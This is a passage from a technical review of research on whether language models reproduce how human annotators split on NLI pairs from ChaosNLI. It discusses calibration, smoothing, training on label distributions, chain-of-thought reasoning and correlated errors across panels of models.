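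Lee and colleagues liken counting a model's sampled answers to polling many annotators, and reading its probabilities to having one person score every option. The analogy is loose because sampling draws on the same probabilities. With one-token answers and enough samples, the two methods should agree unless the model often writes something other than an option. On 300 trial items, GPT-3's Jensen–Shannon distance from people was 0.334 by counting and 0.330 by reading probabilities. The gap was larger for Stable Vicuna, a smaller chat model (0.504 and 0.328), presumably because many of its replies were not clear answers. For the main tests, Lee and colleagues used whichever method suited each model best in these trials.

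### How close the models came

The study tested three sizes of Flan-T5, Flan-UL2, two sizes of OPT-IML-Max, two versions of GPT-3 and Stable Vicuna. The instruction data for the Flan and OPT-IML models included NLI datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much NLI data the GPT-3 models had been trained on, and Stable Vicuna had been trained on none.

The table gives accuracy against the new majority label on the ChaosNLI pairs and on 299 of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, which people rated on a sliding scale. The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon distance. A dash marks a figure that is missing or that Lee and colleagues give only in a chart. The bottom two rows give Nie and colleagues' figures from 2020.

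| Model | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy | Sliding-scale accuracy | SNLI distance | MNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 0.8 billion | 54.8% | 59.7% | 76.6% | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.1% | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 79.9% | 71.7% | 74.6% | – | – |
| OPT-IML-Max, 30 billion | 77.1% | 65.4% | 68.3% | – | – |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), 175 billion | 62.7% | 63.3% | 69.5% | 0.348 | 0.373 |
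| Stable Vicuna, 13 billion | 34.2% | 45.4% | 61.2% | 0.390 | 0.303 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 64% | – | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| One third for each label | – | – | – | 0.383 | 0.302 |

GPT-3 did worse than a Flan-T5 model one sixteenth its size, so training on the task evidently mattered more than size. On the MNLI pairs, GPT-3's answers were also further from the human label distribution than a guess of one third for each label. Its answers were too certain, with entropy below 0.1 on most pairs, while the entropy of the human labels was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0.

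Stable Vicuna had the opposite problem. Its distances from the human distribution are almost exactly those of a guess that gives each label one-third, and its accuracy on the SNLI pairs is at chance level. Even so, its answers on the MNLI pairs were closer to people's than GPT-3's were.

The sliding-scale results need some care because the ratings had to be converted into three labels afterwards. Most models matched the resulting labels less often than the original ones (14 points less often for Flan-UL2), and Lee and colleagues suspect the conversion is the cause. Model size was also less consistently related to distance from people's answers on these pairs. The smallest Flan-T5 was the furthest of its family from people on ChaosNLI, but not on these pairs.

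Lee and colleagues also picked out the 100 ChaosNLI items on which people disagreed most.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 most disputed | Distance, 100 most disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 0.8 billion | 44.0% | 0.256 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 52.0% | 0.300 |
| Flan-UL2 | 50.3% | 0.321 |
| OPT-IML-Max, 30 billion | 50.7% | 0.266 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 50.0% | 0.435 |
| Stable Vicuna | 42.7% | 0.189 |

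In Lee and colleagues' figures, accuracy fell for the better models. Distance from the human distribution rose for GPT-3 and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, but fell for the small Flan-T5 and for Stable Vicuna, which came closest of all. The figures therefore do not support their statement that accuracy plunged and distance rose for every model. They call Stable Vicuna's result a coincidence, but I think arithmetic explains it better. On the most disputed pairs, the human labels are close to evenly spread, so a model that is unsure about everything will be close to them even if it doesn't understand the pair.

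The results also depended on the prompt's wording. When Lee and colleagues varied it, GPT-3's accuracy on the SNLI pairs fell from 62.7% to 50.1%, and its distance from the human distribution rose from 0.348 to 0.402. The small Flan-T5, which had been trained on those wordings, gained nine points of accuracy.

### A prompt that never mentioned disagreement

The prompt told the model to "determine if the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise" and to pick an option. A person would answer with their own reading. Someone who is sure that Sir James's nod means agreement may know that others would call the pair neutral, but the question gives them no reason to mention it.

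Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that Lee and colleagues never instructed the models to consider that people might disagree. Ni and colleagues mainly studied the effect of reasoning, but they also compared two ways of getting a distribution from a model. In one, the model stated what proportion of annotators would say yes. In the other, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers.

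In 120 matched comparisons, the stated proportion was closer than counting to the human proportion 92.5% of the time on a random sample of items and 98.3% of the time on items that divided people. It was also better at identifying which items people would dispute. Counting was usually better at finding the majority label, with the stated proportion doing better only 28% of the time.

This supports asking the model directly for the split, with some reservations. The data covered hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot replies, not NLI. Counting was at a disadvantage because ten samples can only give shares in steps of 10%, and Ni and colleagues drew them at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, which favours the most likely answer. Both kinds of prompt told the model to consider possible disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much that instruction would have helped Lee and colleagues'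 models.

### Asking for the split

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) directly asked a much newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, to predict how 100 annotators had divided on each of the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The model made its predictions in August 2026 and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Lail measures error by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of the three labels, which gives twice the total variation distance. The average error was 0.458, so about 23 of every 100 votes would have to change label for the two distributions to match. Two halves of the human panel, 50 people each, differed by 0.158, or about 8 votes in 100. Lail treats that as the noise floor, and the model's error is about three times as large.

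This comparison favors the model. Both halves of the panel have sampling error, but a model that matched the population's exact shares would have none, so it should differ from a panel of 50 by only about 0.11.

Still, the prediction was closer to the human distribution than anything Lee and colleagues obtained by asking for a label. Matching that distribution would have meant moving 29 votes for their 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and between 37 and 40 for GPT-3. The model that made the prediction is also three years newer, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from asking a different question.

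The model's stated confidence was much less useful. It averaged 90.3, and its correlation with the error was only −0.13, whereas a reliable signal would have a strongly negative correlation. Lail wanted to know which pairs to send to people for more labels. Sending the 10% of pairs with the lowest stated confidence removed 8.1 units of error, while sending a random 10% removed 8.3. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3.

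An experiment with dice illustrates how odd these confidence ratings are. Lail described 500 imaginary three-sided dice to the same model, some in more detail than others, and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. With no information about the bias, the model's average error was 0.53 and its confidence was 90.9, perhaps because it assumed a fair die. When the description said only that the die was weighted, the error was 0.54 and the confidence was 0.4. With a strong description, the prediction was almost perfect, with an error of 0.007, but the confidence was only 14.8.

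### Closer without knowing more

If GPT-3's answers were too far from people's because it was too confident, an experimenter can lower its confidence without further training. *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) did this with a RoBERTa classifier trained on single labels.

They tried dividing the classifier's raw scores by a constant (the temperature in Chen and colleagues' formula). They also tried taking some probability from the top label and sharing it equally among all three labels. For each method, they adjusted one number per dataset until the average entropy of the predictions matched that of the human labels.

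| | KL, SNLI pairs | KL, MNLI pairs | Accuracy, SNLI pairs | Accuracy, MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa as trained | 0.548 | 0.799 | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Scores divided by a constant | 0.281 | 0.324 | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Probability shared out | 0.326 | 0.347 | 71.0% | 60.4% |

The KL divergence fell by at least 40% in every case, while accuracy stayed the same because neither operation changes which label ranks highest.

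The pair about Liddy's campaign, which people labeled 66% entailment, 32% neutral and 2% contradiction, shows the mechanism. If a classifier gives entailment 0.98 and the other labels 0.01 each, its KL divergence from the human labels is 0.86 nats, nearly all of it because the classifier gives only 0.01 to neutral. Taking 0.48 from entailment and sharing it equally among the three labels gives 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, which lowers the divergence to 0.16. But the new probabilities still don't reflect that people were divided mainly between entailment and neutral, since they give contradiction 17% when only 2% of people chose it.

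Zhang and colleagues found this side effect in their data. People seldom split between entailment and contradiction. On average, they give the less popular of the two a share of 0.03, and the original classifier gave it 0.02. Smoothing the classifier's probabilities tripled its figure to 0.06. The classifier was also no longer confident about any pair, although people agree strongly on some. With still more smoothing, the Jensen–Shannon distance became lower on the disputed pairs than on the clear ones, much as it was for Stable Vicuna.

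Assigning each label a probability of one third gives a KL divergence of about 0.367 on the MNLI pairs, since the human labels have an entropy of 0.732 nats. The original classifier did far worse, at 0.799, and the smoothed versions did barely better than the one-third guess.

Which distribution counts as closer to people's can also depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues compared the labels of four linguists with the 100-person distributions for 341 MNLI pairs. The linguists' KL divergence was 3.604, about ten times that of a guess giving each label one third (0.364). By total variation, the linguists did better than the guess, 0.296 against 0.350. With only four people, a label often gets no votes, and these zeros inflate the KL divergence.

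A smaller distance from the human distribution is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another at predicting human disagreement, unless the two are about equally confident. It is more useful to check whether a model is less confident on the pairs that divide people than on other pairs, a difference that smoothing every prediction by the same amount can't create.

### Training on all the labels

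Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the classifier where people disagree. They replaced 10,000 singly labelled pairs in its training data with 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs that had ten labels each, keeping the total number of labels the same. On the MNLI pairs the KL divergence fell to 0.179, and accuracy against the 100-person majority rose from 60.4% to 69.0%. Accuracy against the original labels fell from 67.0% to 64.6%.

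The extra labels may not account for all of the improvement. The added pairs came from the same disputed collection as the test pairs, and the same kind of crowd had labelled them under the same instructions, so adding them with a single label each might also have helped.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, removes this difficulty by training every version of the DeBERTa classifier on the same 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs. One version learned from only the majority label, and one from the share of 100 annotators who chose each label. Five more learned from smoothed labels, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability is spread evenly over the three labels. With $\alpha=0.3$, for example, the majority label gets 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

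On 467 test pairs, the KL divergence was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with the full shares. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the human labels was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, and 0.643 with the full shares. Smoothing achieved more than half of the gain in KL divergence but almost none of the gain in identifying disputed pairs. Accuracy was 76.9% with majority labels and 77.8% with the full shares, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that much of Zhang and colleagues' gain in accuracy came from the kind of pair they added.

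Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed. These are the KL divergences:

| Training labels | Most agreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Full shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing has a lower error than the full shares on the disputed third of pairs, but more than twice the error on the clear pairs. It would therefore come out ahead on a test made up only of disputed pairs.

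*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) argues that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of one. On ChaosNLI, training on this distribution raised accuracy from 51.75% to 55.3%, cut KL divergence from 0.367 to 0.319, and raised the entropy correlation from 0.130 to 0.284. These scores are low because Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed text representation. They report an average cut in KL divergence of 32% over three datasets, but their figures are 13% for ChaosNLI, 16% for politeness ratings and 32% for images, which average about 20%.

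None of these experiments trained a chat model. The nearest comparison comes from a shared competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). Teams predicted how four annotators had labelled pairs from VariErr, a set of 500 MNLI pairs. The winner, a BERT-based classifier that learned each annotator's habits, had an error of 0.233. Three teams that worked with large language models had errors between 0.356 and 0.449, and always giving the most frequent distribution produced an error of 0.595. However, the winner's input included the annotators' written explanations, which often reveal the label they support, and it was trained on the same four people whose labels it predicted.

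### How many labels are enough

Collecting one hundred labels per pair is expensive, so Kohli repeated the training with random subsets of the annotators. For each subset size, the table gives the improvement over majority labels as a share of the improvement with all one hundred labels.

| Annotators per pair | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
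| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which takes only a few people to estimate. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more people to estimate. These numbers come from small classifiers and a fixed set of pairs, and they don't show whether a given budget is better spent on more labels or more pairs.

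For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral, and compared them with the option probabilities of 13 recent models that accept both images and text. Accuracy on the text pairs ranged from 70% to 91%, and the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.244 to 0.377. The entropy of a model's answers correlated only weakly with human uncertainty, as measured by the entropy of the labels and by the annotators' ratings of their own confidence. The median correlation across the two measures was 0.235.

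With only five labels per pair, the link with label entropy looks weaker than it is. Kohli found that the entropy of three labels correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, and the entropy of ten at 0.74. Even a model that predicted exactly how 100 people would divide would therefore fall well short of a perfect correlation with the entropy of five labels.

Riedler and colleagues collected confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings averaged 5.39 on text pairs where all five people agreed and 4.67 where they split three to two. Most people who disagreed were still fairly sure of their answers, as one might expect from the Nur Jahan pair.

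## Reasoning before the answer

Most of the models in these comparisons answered immediately. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, sometimes several pages long. On a pair that divides people, this could bring a model's labels closer to people's or move them further away. For Sir James's nod, the chain of thought might include arguments for both entailment and neutral and end without strongly favoring either. It might also end firmly on one of the two. This is at least as likely, because developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a problem has one right answer.

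### Seven models, before and after

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models from 2025 on ChaosNLI. They listed the three labels as lettered options in the prompt and did not mention that people might disagree.

They read each model's raw scores for the three letters twice. The first reading came before any reasoning. The second came after the model had written its whole chain of thought. To turn the scores into shares, they divided each by the total:

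$$p_j=\frac{s_j}{s_A+s_B+s_C}$$

Dividing each raw score by the total gives much less extreme probabilities than the usual exponential formula. Scores of 30, 20 and 10 become 50%, 33% and 17%, whereas the exponential formula at a temperature of 1 would give the first option nearly 100%. Chen and colleagues preferred division because the exponential formula can change the entropy of the scores. Division would fail with negative scores, but the scores for the three letters were typically above 10.

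The table shows each figure before and after reasoning. Accuracy is presumably measured against the majority of the 100 new labels.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI JSD | SNLI accuracy | SNLI JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 68.8% → 64.4% | 0.093 → 0.080 | 66.8% → 77.8% | 0.144 → 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 66.6% → 68.9% | 0.082 → 0.077 | 61.5% → 75.0% | 0.133 → 0.123 |
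| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 73.4% → 67.2% | 0.080 → 0.072 | 68.9% → 76.4% | 0.127 → 0.115 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 61.4% → 60.9% | 0.088 → 0.082 | 73.8% → 77.5% | 0.133 → 0.122 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 67.0% → 64.0% | 0.082 → 0.077 | 54.5% → 75.6% | 0.134 → 0.120 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 70.5% → 61.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 0.124 → 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.7% → 67.2% | 0.095 → 0.077 | 59.6% → 77.2% | 0.145 → 0.119 |

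On the SNLI pairs, reasoning raised every model's accuracy, by 11 points on average. On the MNLI pairs, it lowered the accuracy of five models and raised that of two, and the average barely changed (64.5% without reasoning, 64.9% with it). On both sets, JSD fell for every model except Seed-OSS. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually brings a model's distribution closer to people's, even when it makes the top answer less accurate.

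The scores without reasoning need some caution, because these models were trained to answer only after reasoning. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b scored below 46% on the MNLI pairs, the score it would have got by always giving the most common label. Some of its 23-point gain with reasoning probably comes from returning to the way it was trained to answer.

### How large the fall in JSD is

The formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix includes the square root, which would make these figures distances, but they look more like divergences, which omit the root. On MNLI, the second panel of 100 people had a distance of 0.070 from the first. If the distilled Qwen model's 0.072 were also a distance, the model would match people almost as well as people match each other, even though it found the majority label only 67% of the time.

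Before reasoning, the seven models were not much better than the one-third guess, as one would expect from a formula that turns even a confident answer into 50%, 33% and 17%. They scored between 0.077 and 0.095 on MNLI and between 0.124 and 0.145 on SNLI. The guess has an average divergence of at least 0.091 on MNLI and 0.147 on SNLI. These bounds are the squares of the average distances that Nie and colleagues found for it (0.302 and 0.383), since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. After reasoning, the models' scores fell by an average of about 0.007 (8%) on MNLI and 0.014 (10%) on SNLI.

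The divergence more plausibly fell because reasoning made the models' shares less even than because it made them flatter. Once a model has reasoned its way to a label, its scores lean further towards that label, and a slight lean improves shares that started out too even. Flattening can also lower a divergence without better predicting where people disagree, but that seems unlikely here, since the shares were already close to flat and flattening them completely would bring a model back to at least 0.091 on MNLI.

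Either way, the change may be in the sharpness of the shares rather than in the model's grasp of the disagreement. Spearman's rank correlation helps to check this because it compares only the order of the labels, so making every answer sharper or flatter doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues found that it fluctuated during reasoning without a consistent trend. They don't report the entropy of the shares before and after reasoning, which would show how much of the fall came from sharpness.

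### Giving one model another's reasoning

If a model's distribution improves after reasoning, the reasoning text could be responsible, or the model could have had a good distribution all along and shown it only after reasoning. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues inserted the chain of thought that one model had written for a pair into another model's prompt, as if the second model had written it. With seven writers and seven answerers, this gave 49 combinations for each dataset.

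JSD fell in nearly all of them, whichever model had written the reasoning, and the fall was spread widely over the pairs. Chen and colleagues read this as evidence that the reasoning carries useful information from one model to another. A control with reasoning written for a different pair would have made this evidence stronger. If irrelevant text also lowered JSD, the benefit would come only from letting the model answer in the position where it had learned to answer.

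They then measured how much the writer and the answerer each mattered. Picture the 49 scores as a grid, with a row for each answering model and a column for each source of reasoning. If every column held the same number from top to bottom, only the reasoning would matter. If every row held the same number from left to right, only the answering model would. An analysis of variance splits the variation in the grid into a part that follows the rows, a part that follows the columns, and a remainder that neither explains. These are the percentages after the full chain of thought:

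| | Answering model | Reasoning text | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| MNLI JSD | 83.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| MNLI rank correlation | 71.1% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| SNLI accuracy | 0.2% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| SNLI JSD | 67.7% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| SNLI rank correlation | 81.7% | 3.3% | 15.0% |

Almost all the differences in accuracy came from which model wrote the reasoning, and most of the differences in how probability was spread across the labels came from which model read it. Chen and colleagues describe long reasoning as good at choosing the top answer but poor at dividing the remaining probability among the others.

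For Sir James's nod, 63 people chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Suppose two models read another model's reasoning, which ends by choosing neutral. The reasoning will almost certainly lead both to answer neutral, but each model's own habits determine which label comes second. One might give raw scores of 30 to neutral, 24 to entailment and 18 to contradiction, while the other swaps the last two scores. Both then give neutral a 42% share, but the first gives entailment 33% and the second gives it 25%. Matching people's shares would mean moving about 30 of every 100 votes for the first model and 38 for the second.

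The percentages in the table, however, describe scores averaged over a whole dataset, so 99.5% does not mean that the reasoning determined the label on 99.5% of the pairs. They also do not show how big the effects are. The seven models' own JSD scores after reasoning on MNLI were all between 0.072 and 0.083, so even 83.3% of the variation is a small amount.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Chen and colleagues also divided each chain of thought into ten parts of roughly equal length, cutting at the ends of sentences where they could. At each cut they closed the reasoning and added the words "Based on the reasoning so far, the Answer is:", then read the scores. Repeating the analysis of variance at each cut shows when the text starts to matter. This is the reasoning's percentage on the MNLI pairs:

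| Share of the reasoning seen | Accuracy | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 8.5% |
| All | 99.5% | 8.7% |

The reasoning affects accuracy mostly near its end, and the last tenth makes a great difference, probably because chains of thought usually end by naming the answer. In examples that Chen and colleagues print from the story task, αNLI, the models finish with lines such as "Therefore, A is correct." A model then only has to copy the letter. The 99.5% therefore shows that the models follow a stated conclusion, but not that they follow the argument. Removing the closing lines would help test whether they do, but Chen and colleagues leave experiments on the format of the reasoning to future work.

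The same closing lines may explain why the text has so little effect on the rest of the distribution. A chain of thought that ends with "A is correct" does not include an estimate of how many people would choose B or C.

### Whose habits are these?

The answering model's importance for JSD could partly result from dividing raw scores by their total. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change a model's answers, but it changes the shares. Scores of 25, 22 and 20 become 37%, 33% and 30%, while 45, 42 and 40 become 35%, 33% and 31%. A model with higher scores will therefore look less certain than one with lower scores, even if the gaps between their scores are the same, and the analysis of variance will attribute the difference to the model.

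Chen and colleagues partly address this with a second analysis on MNLI, which uses the exponential formula at a temperature of 10. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change that formula's result. The answering model then accounted for 77.1% of the variation in JSD and the reasoning text for 13.3%, so the main result holds. But they used one temperature for all seven models, so models whose scores are further apart will still look more certain. Fitting a temperature to each model would remove this difference.

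The rank correlation is better evidence because none of these choices affects it. When two models give a pair the same top label, their rank correlations with people on that pair can differ only if they order the other two labels differently. The answering model's large percentage on this measure suggests that models really do differ in which label they rank second.

### One chain of thought is one sample

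There is a deeper problem with reading probabilities after a chain of thought. The reading describes what the model would answer given that particular text. The model might have written something else. Its real spread of answers to a pair is an average over all the chains of thought $r$ that it could write:

$$P(y)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(y\mid r)$$

Suppose that a model's reasoning about Sir James's nod leads to entailment in 60% of runs and to neutral in the other 40%, which is close to the split among people. After any one chain of thought, the model would still give almost all the probability to a single label. Dividing the scores by their total spreads them more evenly across the labels, but that spread comes from the formula and doesn't measure how often the model's answer would change between runs.

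Randomness in sampling affects which reasoning the model writes, so Chen and colleagues' point that it does not affect their readings holds only once the reasoning is fixed. They acknowledge that first-token probabilities are an approximation, but their comparisons between models may still hold. Collecting many chains of thought would have taken a lot of computing time, since reading all the cuts for one model, one dataset and one source of reasoning took about 20 hours on two large graphics processors.

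Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used repeated runs of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, for the competition on the four-annotator VariErr pairs. They asked the model to guess the distribution of the labels and told it to think about how different annotators might read the pair. That instruction slightly reduced the average distance from the annotators' distribution, from about 0.24 to 0.22 on the 400 training pairs, which the team could use for testing because it had not trained on them.

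On those pairs, a single run had a distance of 0.22, and averaging ten runs cut it to 0.20. Always giving the average distribution of the whole set scored 0.27. (The competition's final ranking, in which the averaged method had an error of 0.356, apparently used a different scale.)

Part of this gain is guaranteed, because an average guess can never be further from people's judgments than the individual guesses are on average. The ten guesses differed most on the pairs where the model was furthest from people, and averaging helped most on those pairs. Where the runs agreed, the average stayed as sharp as the single guesses. Ruiz and colleagues compared averaging with blending each guess with an even split, which also raised the entropy but did not bring the guesses closer to people. At least on these pairs, flattening alone does not account for the improvement.

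Some of the runs were also much better than the average. Picking whichever of the ten was closest to the human answers each time would have given a distance of 0.11. Ruiz and colleagues tried to find the best run without using the human answers, by having a language model grade every step of the reasoning. This method raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems, but on VariErr it was no better than a single run. They suspect this is because the training of reasoning models rewards precise steps in mathematics but not careful accounts of how people might disagree.

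### Does the kind of training matter?

Ni and colleagues tested that suspicion more directly, though on their five datasets of hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences and not on NLI. They compared chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models, using five sizes of each, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They ran the chat models, which had learned from people's preferences between answers, both with and without a request to reason first. The largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason at length from rewards for answers that a program can check, and the four smaller ones had learned by imitating its output.

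Each model estimated the share of annotators who would say yes to an item. The error is the gap between the estimated and real shares, so an estimate of 40% when 60% said yes has an error of 0.20. The table gives the average error across the five datasets and five sizes, for items drawn at random and for items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. Some prompts included five solved examples.

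| | Random items | Random items, with examples | Disputed items | Disputed items, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat models, asked to reason | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning models | 0.228 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Asking a chat model to reason first reduced its error in all four columns. In 50 matched comparisons, its answers were closer to people's when it reasoned first 72% of the time on random items and 70% of the time on disputed ones. The reasoning models were the best of the three on random items, most of which people agree about. On disputed items, they beat the chat models in only 18% of the comparisons.

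Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers harms a model's ability to predict disagreement. But four of the five reasoning models had not had that training themselves, and the averages support only a narrower claim. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did better on disputed items than chat models that did not reason, and worse than chat models that did. They came last only when the prompt included examples. When Ni and colleagues instead asked for the single most likely label and counted ten answers, the reasoning models found the majority label more often than the chat models did. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning mainly determines the top answer.

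Making the model reason for longer rarely improved its predictions by a statistically significant amount. The researchers did this by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", so that the model had to continue.

These results do not conflict with the fall in JSD on ChaosNLI, because the two studies used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models with the same models cut off before they began reasoning, whereas Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that answer without reasoning by default.

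To find out why the reasoning models fell behind, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had made very different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. For example, one post mocks "the left" for panicking over a Supreme Court retirement. The reasoning model typically predicts that all annotators will say such a post is not hate speech, because it contains no slur or profanity. The chat model was more likely to take into account how people with different backgrounds might interpret it. Forty items chosen because the models' predictions differed are weak evidence, and background probably matters more for hate speech than for an entailment item about a nod.

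Reading the guidelines literally could still mislead a model on NLI. A prediction that assumed everyone applied ChaosNLI's "definitely correct" strictly would give neutral a large majority on Sir James's nod, but most people chose entailment.

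## Nine and thirty-two models on the same pairs

A single model usually puts too much weight on one label, whether it answers at once or reasons first. Pooling the labels of several models might correct this. Developers already use panels of models to grade the output of chat models, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 used ChaosNLI to test whether they do.

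In May 2026, Kohli turned from training classifiers to polling nine chat models from seven companies (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). In September, Li, Yu and Li polled 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*).

### One word from each model

Both studies used the same prompt. It shows the premise and the hypothesis, followed by the question "What is the relationship?", and requires one of the three label names as a one-word reply, without defining the labels. Kohli chose the bare names because models have already seen them in NLI training data, so other wording might add variation of its own. But the annotators' instructions did define the labels, so people and models answered different questions. Other researchers have given models the annotators' instructions, and the next section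 covers their results along with the written reasons.

The models ran at temperature 0, so each gave its most likely answer, and the votes don't show how uncertain each model was. Any spread in the votes comes from differences between models.

Each study took 1,000 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and 1,000 from the SNLI part, drawn about equally from the least, middle and most disputed thirds. The studies used the same random seed, so the samples may well be identical. The scores are weak evidence of how models do on NLI in general, because Nie and colleagues chose only disputed pairs for ChaosNLI.

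The table gives accuracy against the majority of the 100 people. "Effective votes" measures how far the models' errors coincide.

| | Nine models | 32 models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, individual models | 64.4% to 71.8% | 59.7% to 72.0% |
| MNLI, average model | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| MNLI, majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| MNLI, pairs that every model got wrong | 51 | 38 |
| MNLI, effective votes | 2.18 | 1.97 |
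| SNLI, best model | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| SNLI, majority vote of the panel | 77.7% | 86.5% |
| SNLI, effective votes | 2.35 | 2.23 |

In the panel of nine, Qwen3-32B made the fewest errors on the MNLI pairs (28.2%) and GPT-4o-mini the most (35.6%). The best of the 32 models labeled 72.0% correctly, about the same as the older 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 that Lee and colleagues tested in 2023 (72.6% on the full set).

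On the SNLI pairs, the 32 models scored between 71.2% and 85.3%, with an average of 81.2%. Strictness might explain part of the difference. Neutral is the majority label for more than half of the SNLI pairs, whereas entailment is the most common label on MNLI, partly because many people accept a probable inference such as Sir James's agreement. A model that uses "entailment" only when the premise guarantees the hypothesis would score higher on the SNLI pairs and lower on the MNLI pairs. This is a guess, and the errors that the nine models shared only partly support it.

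### Pairs that every model got wrong

Kohli found 51 pairs in a sample of 1,000 that all nine models got wrong. If the models made their errors independently, the chance of all nine missing the same pair would be the product of their error rates, about 1 in 25,000, so the sample should contain no such pair. All nine were right on 290 pairs, where independence would give about 29. Li and colleagues found 38 MNLI pairs and 8 SNLI pairs on which all 32 models missed the majority label.

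This kind of independence is an unrealistic standard because some pairs are harder than others for everyone. Li and colleagues make the same point and draw no conclusion about where the shared errors come from.

The nine models' answers on the 51 pairs look more like minority readings than plain mistakes. Thirty-six of the pairs came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, 10 from the middle third and only 5 from the third on which people agreed most. On average, about 35 of the 100 people had given the same answer as the panel, well above the 20 votes that Jiang and de Marneffe suggest as a threshold for counting a label. The panel's answers on the five pairs from the clearest third are the most likely to be plain mistakes, though the crowd can be careless too, as it was with "said the report".

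Kohli also sorted the 51 by the direction of the error:

| Majority label of the people | Label given by the models | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Contradiction | 14 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 12 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 11 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 7 |
| Other | | 7 |

In 26 of the 51 shared errors (51%), the models chose contradiction where most people did not. Kohli compares this with the 16.5% of pairs whose correct label is contradiction and concludes that the models over-use the label. That comparison exaggerates the effect. When the correct label is entailment or neutral, contradiction is one of only two possible wrong answers, so a wrong label picked at random would be contradiction half the time. Between 37 and 44 of the 51 pairs had one of those correct labels, and the models chose contradiction on 59% to 70% of them.

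The entailment pairs are better evidence. People seldom split between entailment and contradiction, so if the models' errors resembled people's disagreements, nearly all of their errors on entailment pairs would be "neutral". Instead, 12 were "contradiction" and 11 were "neutral".

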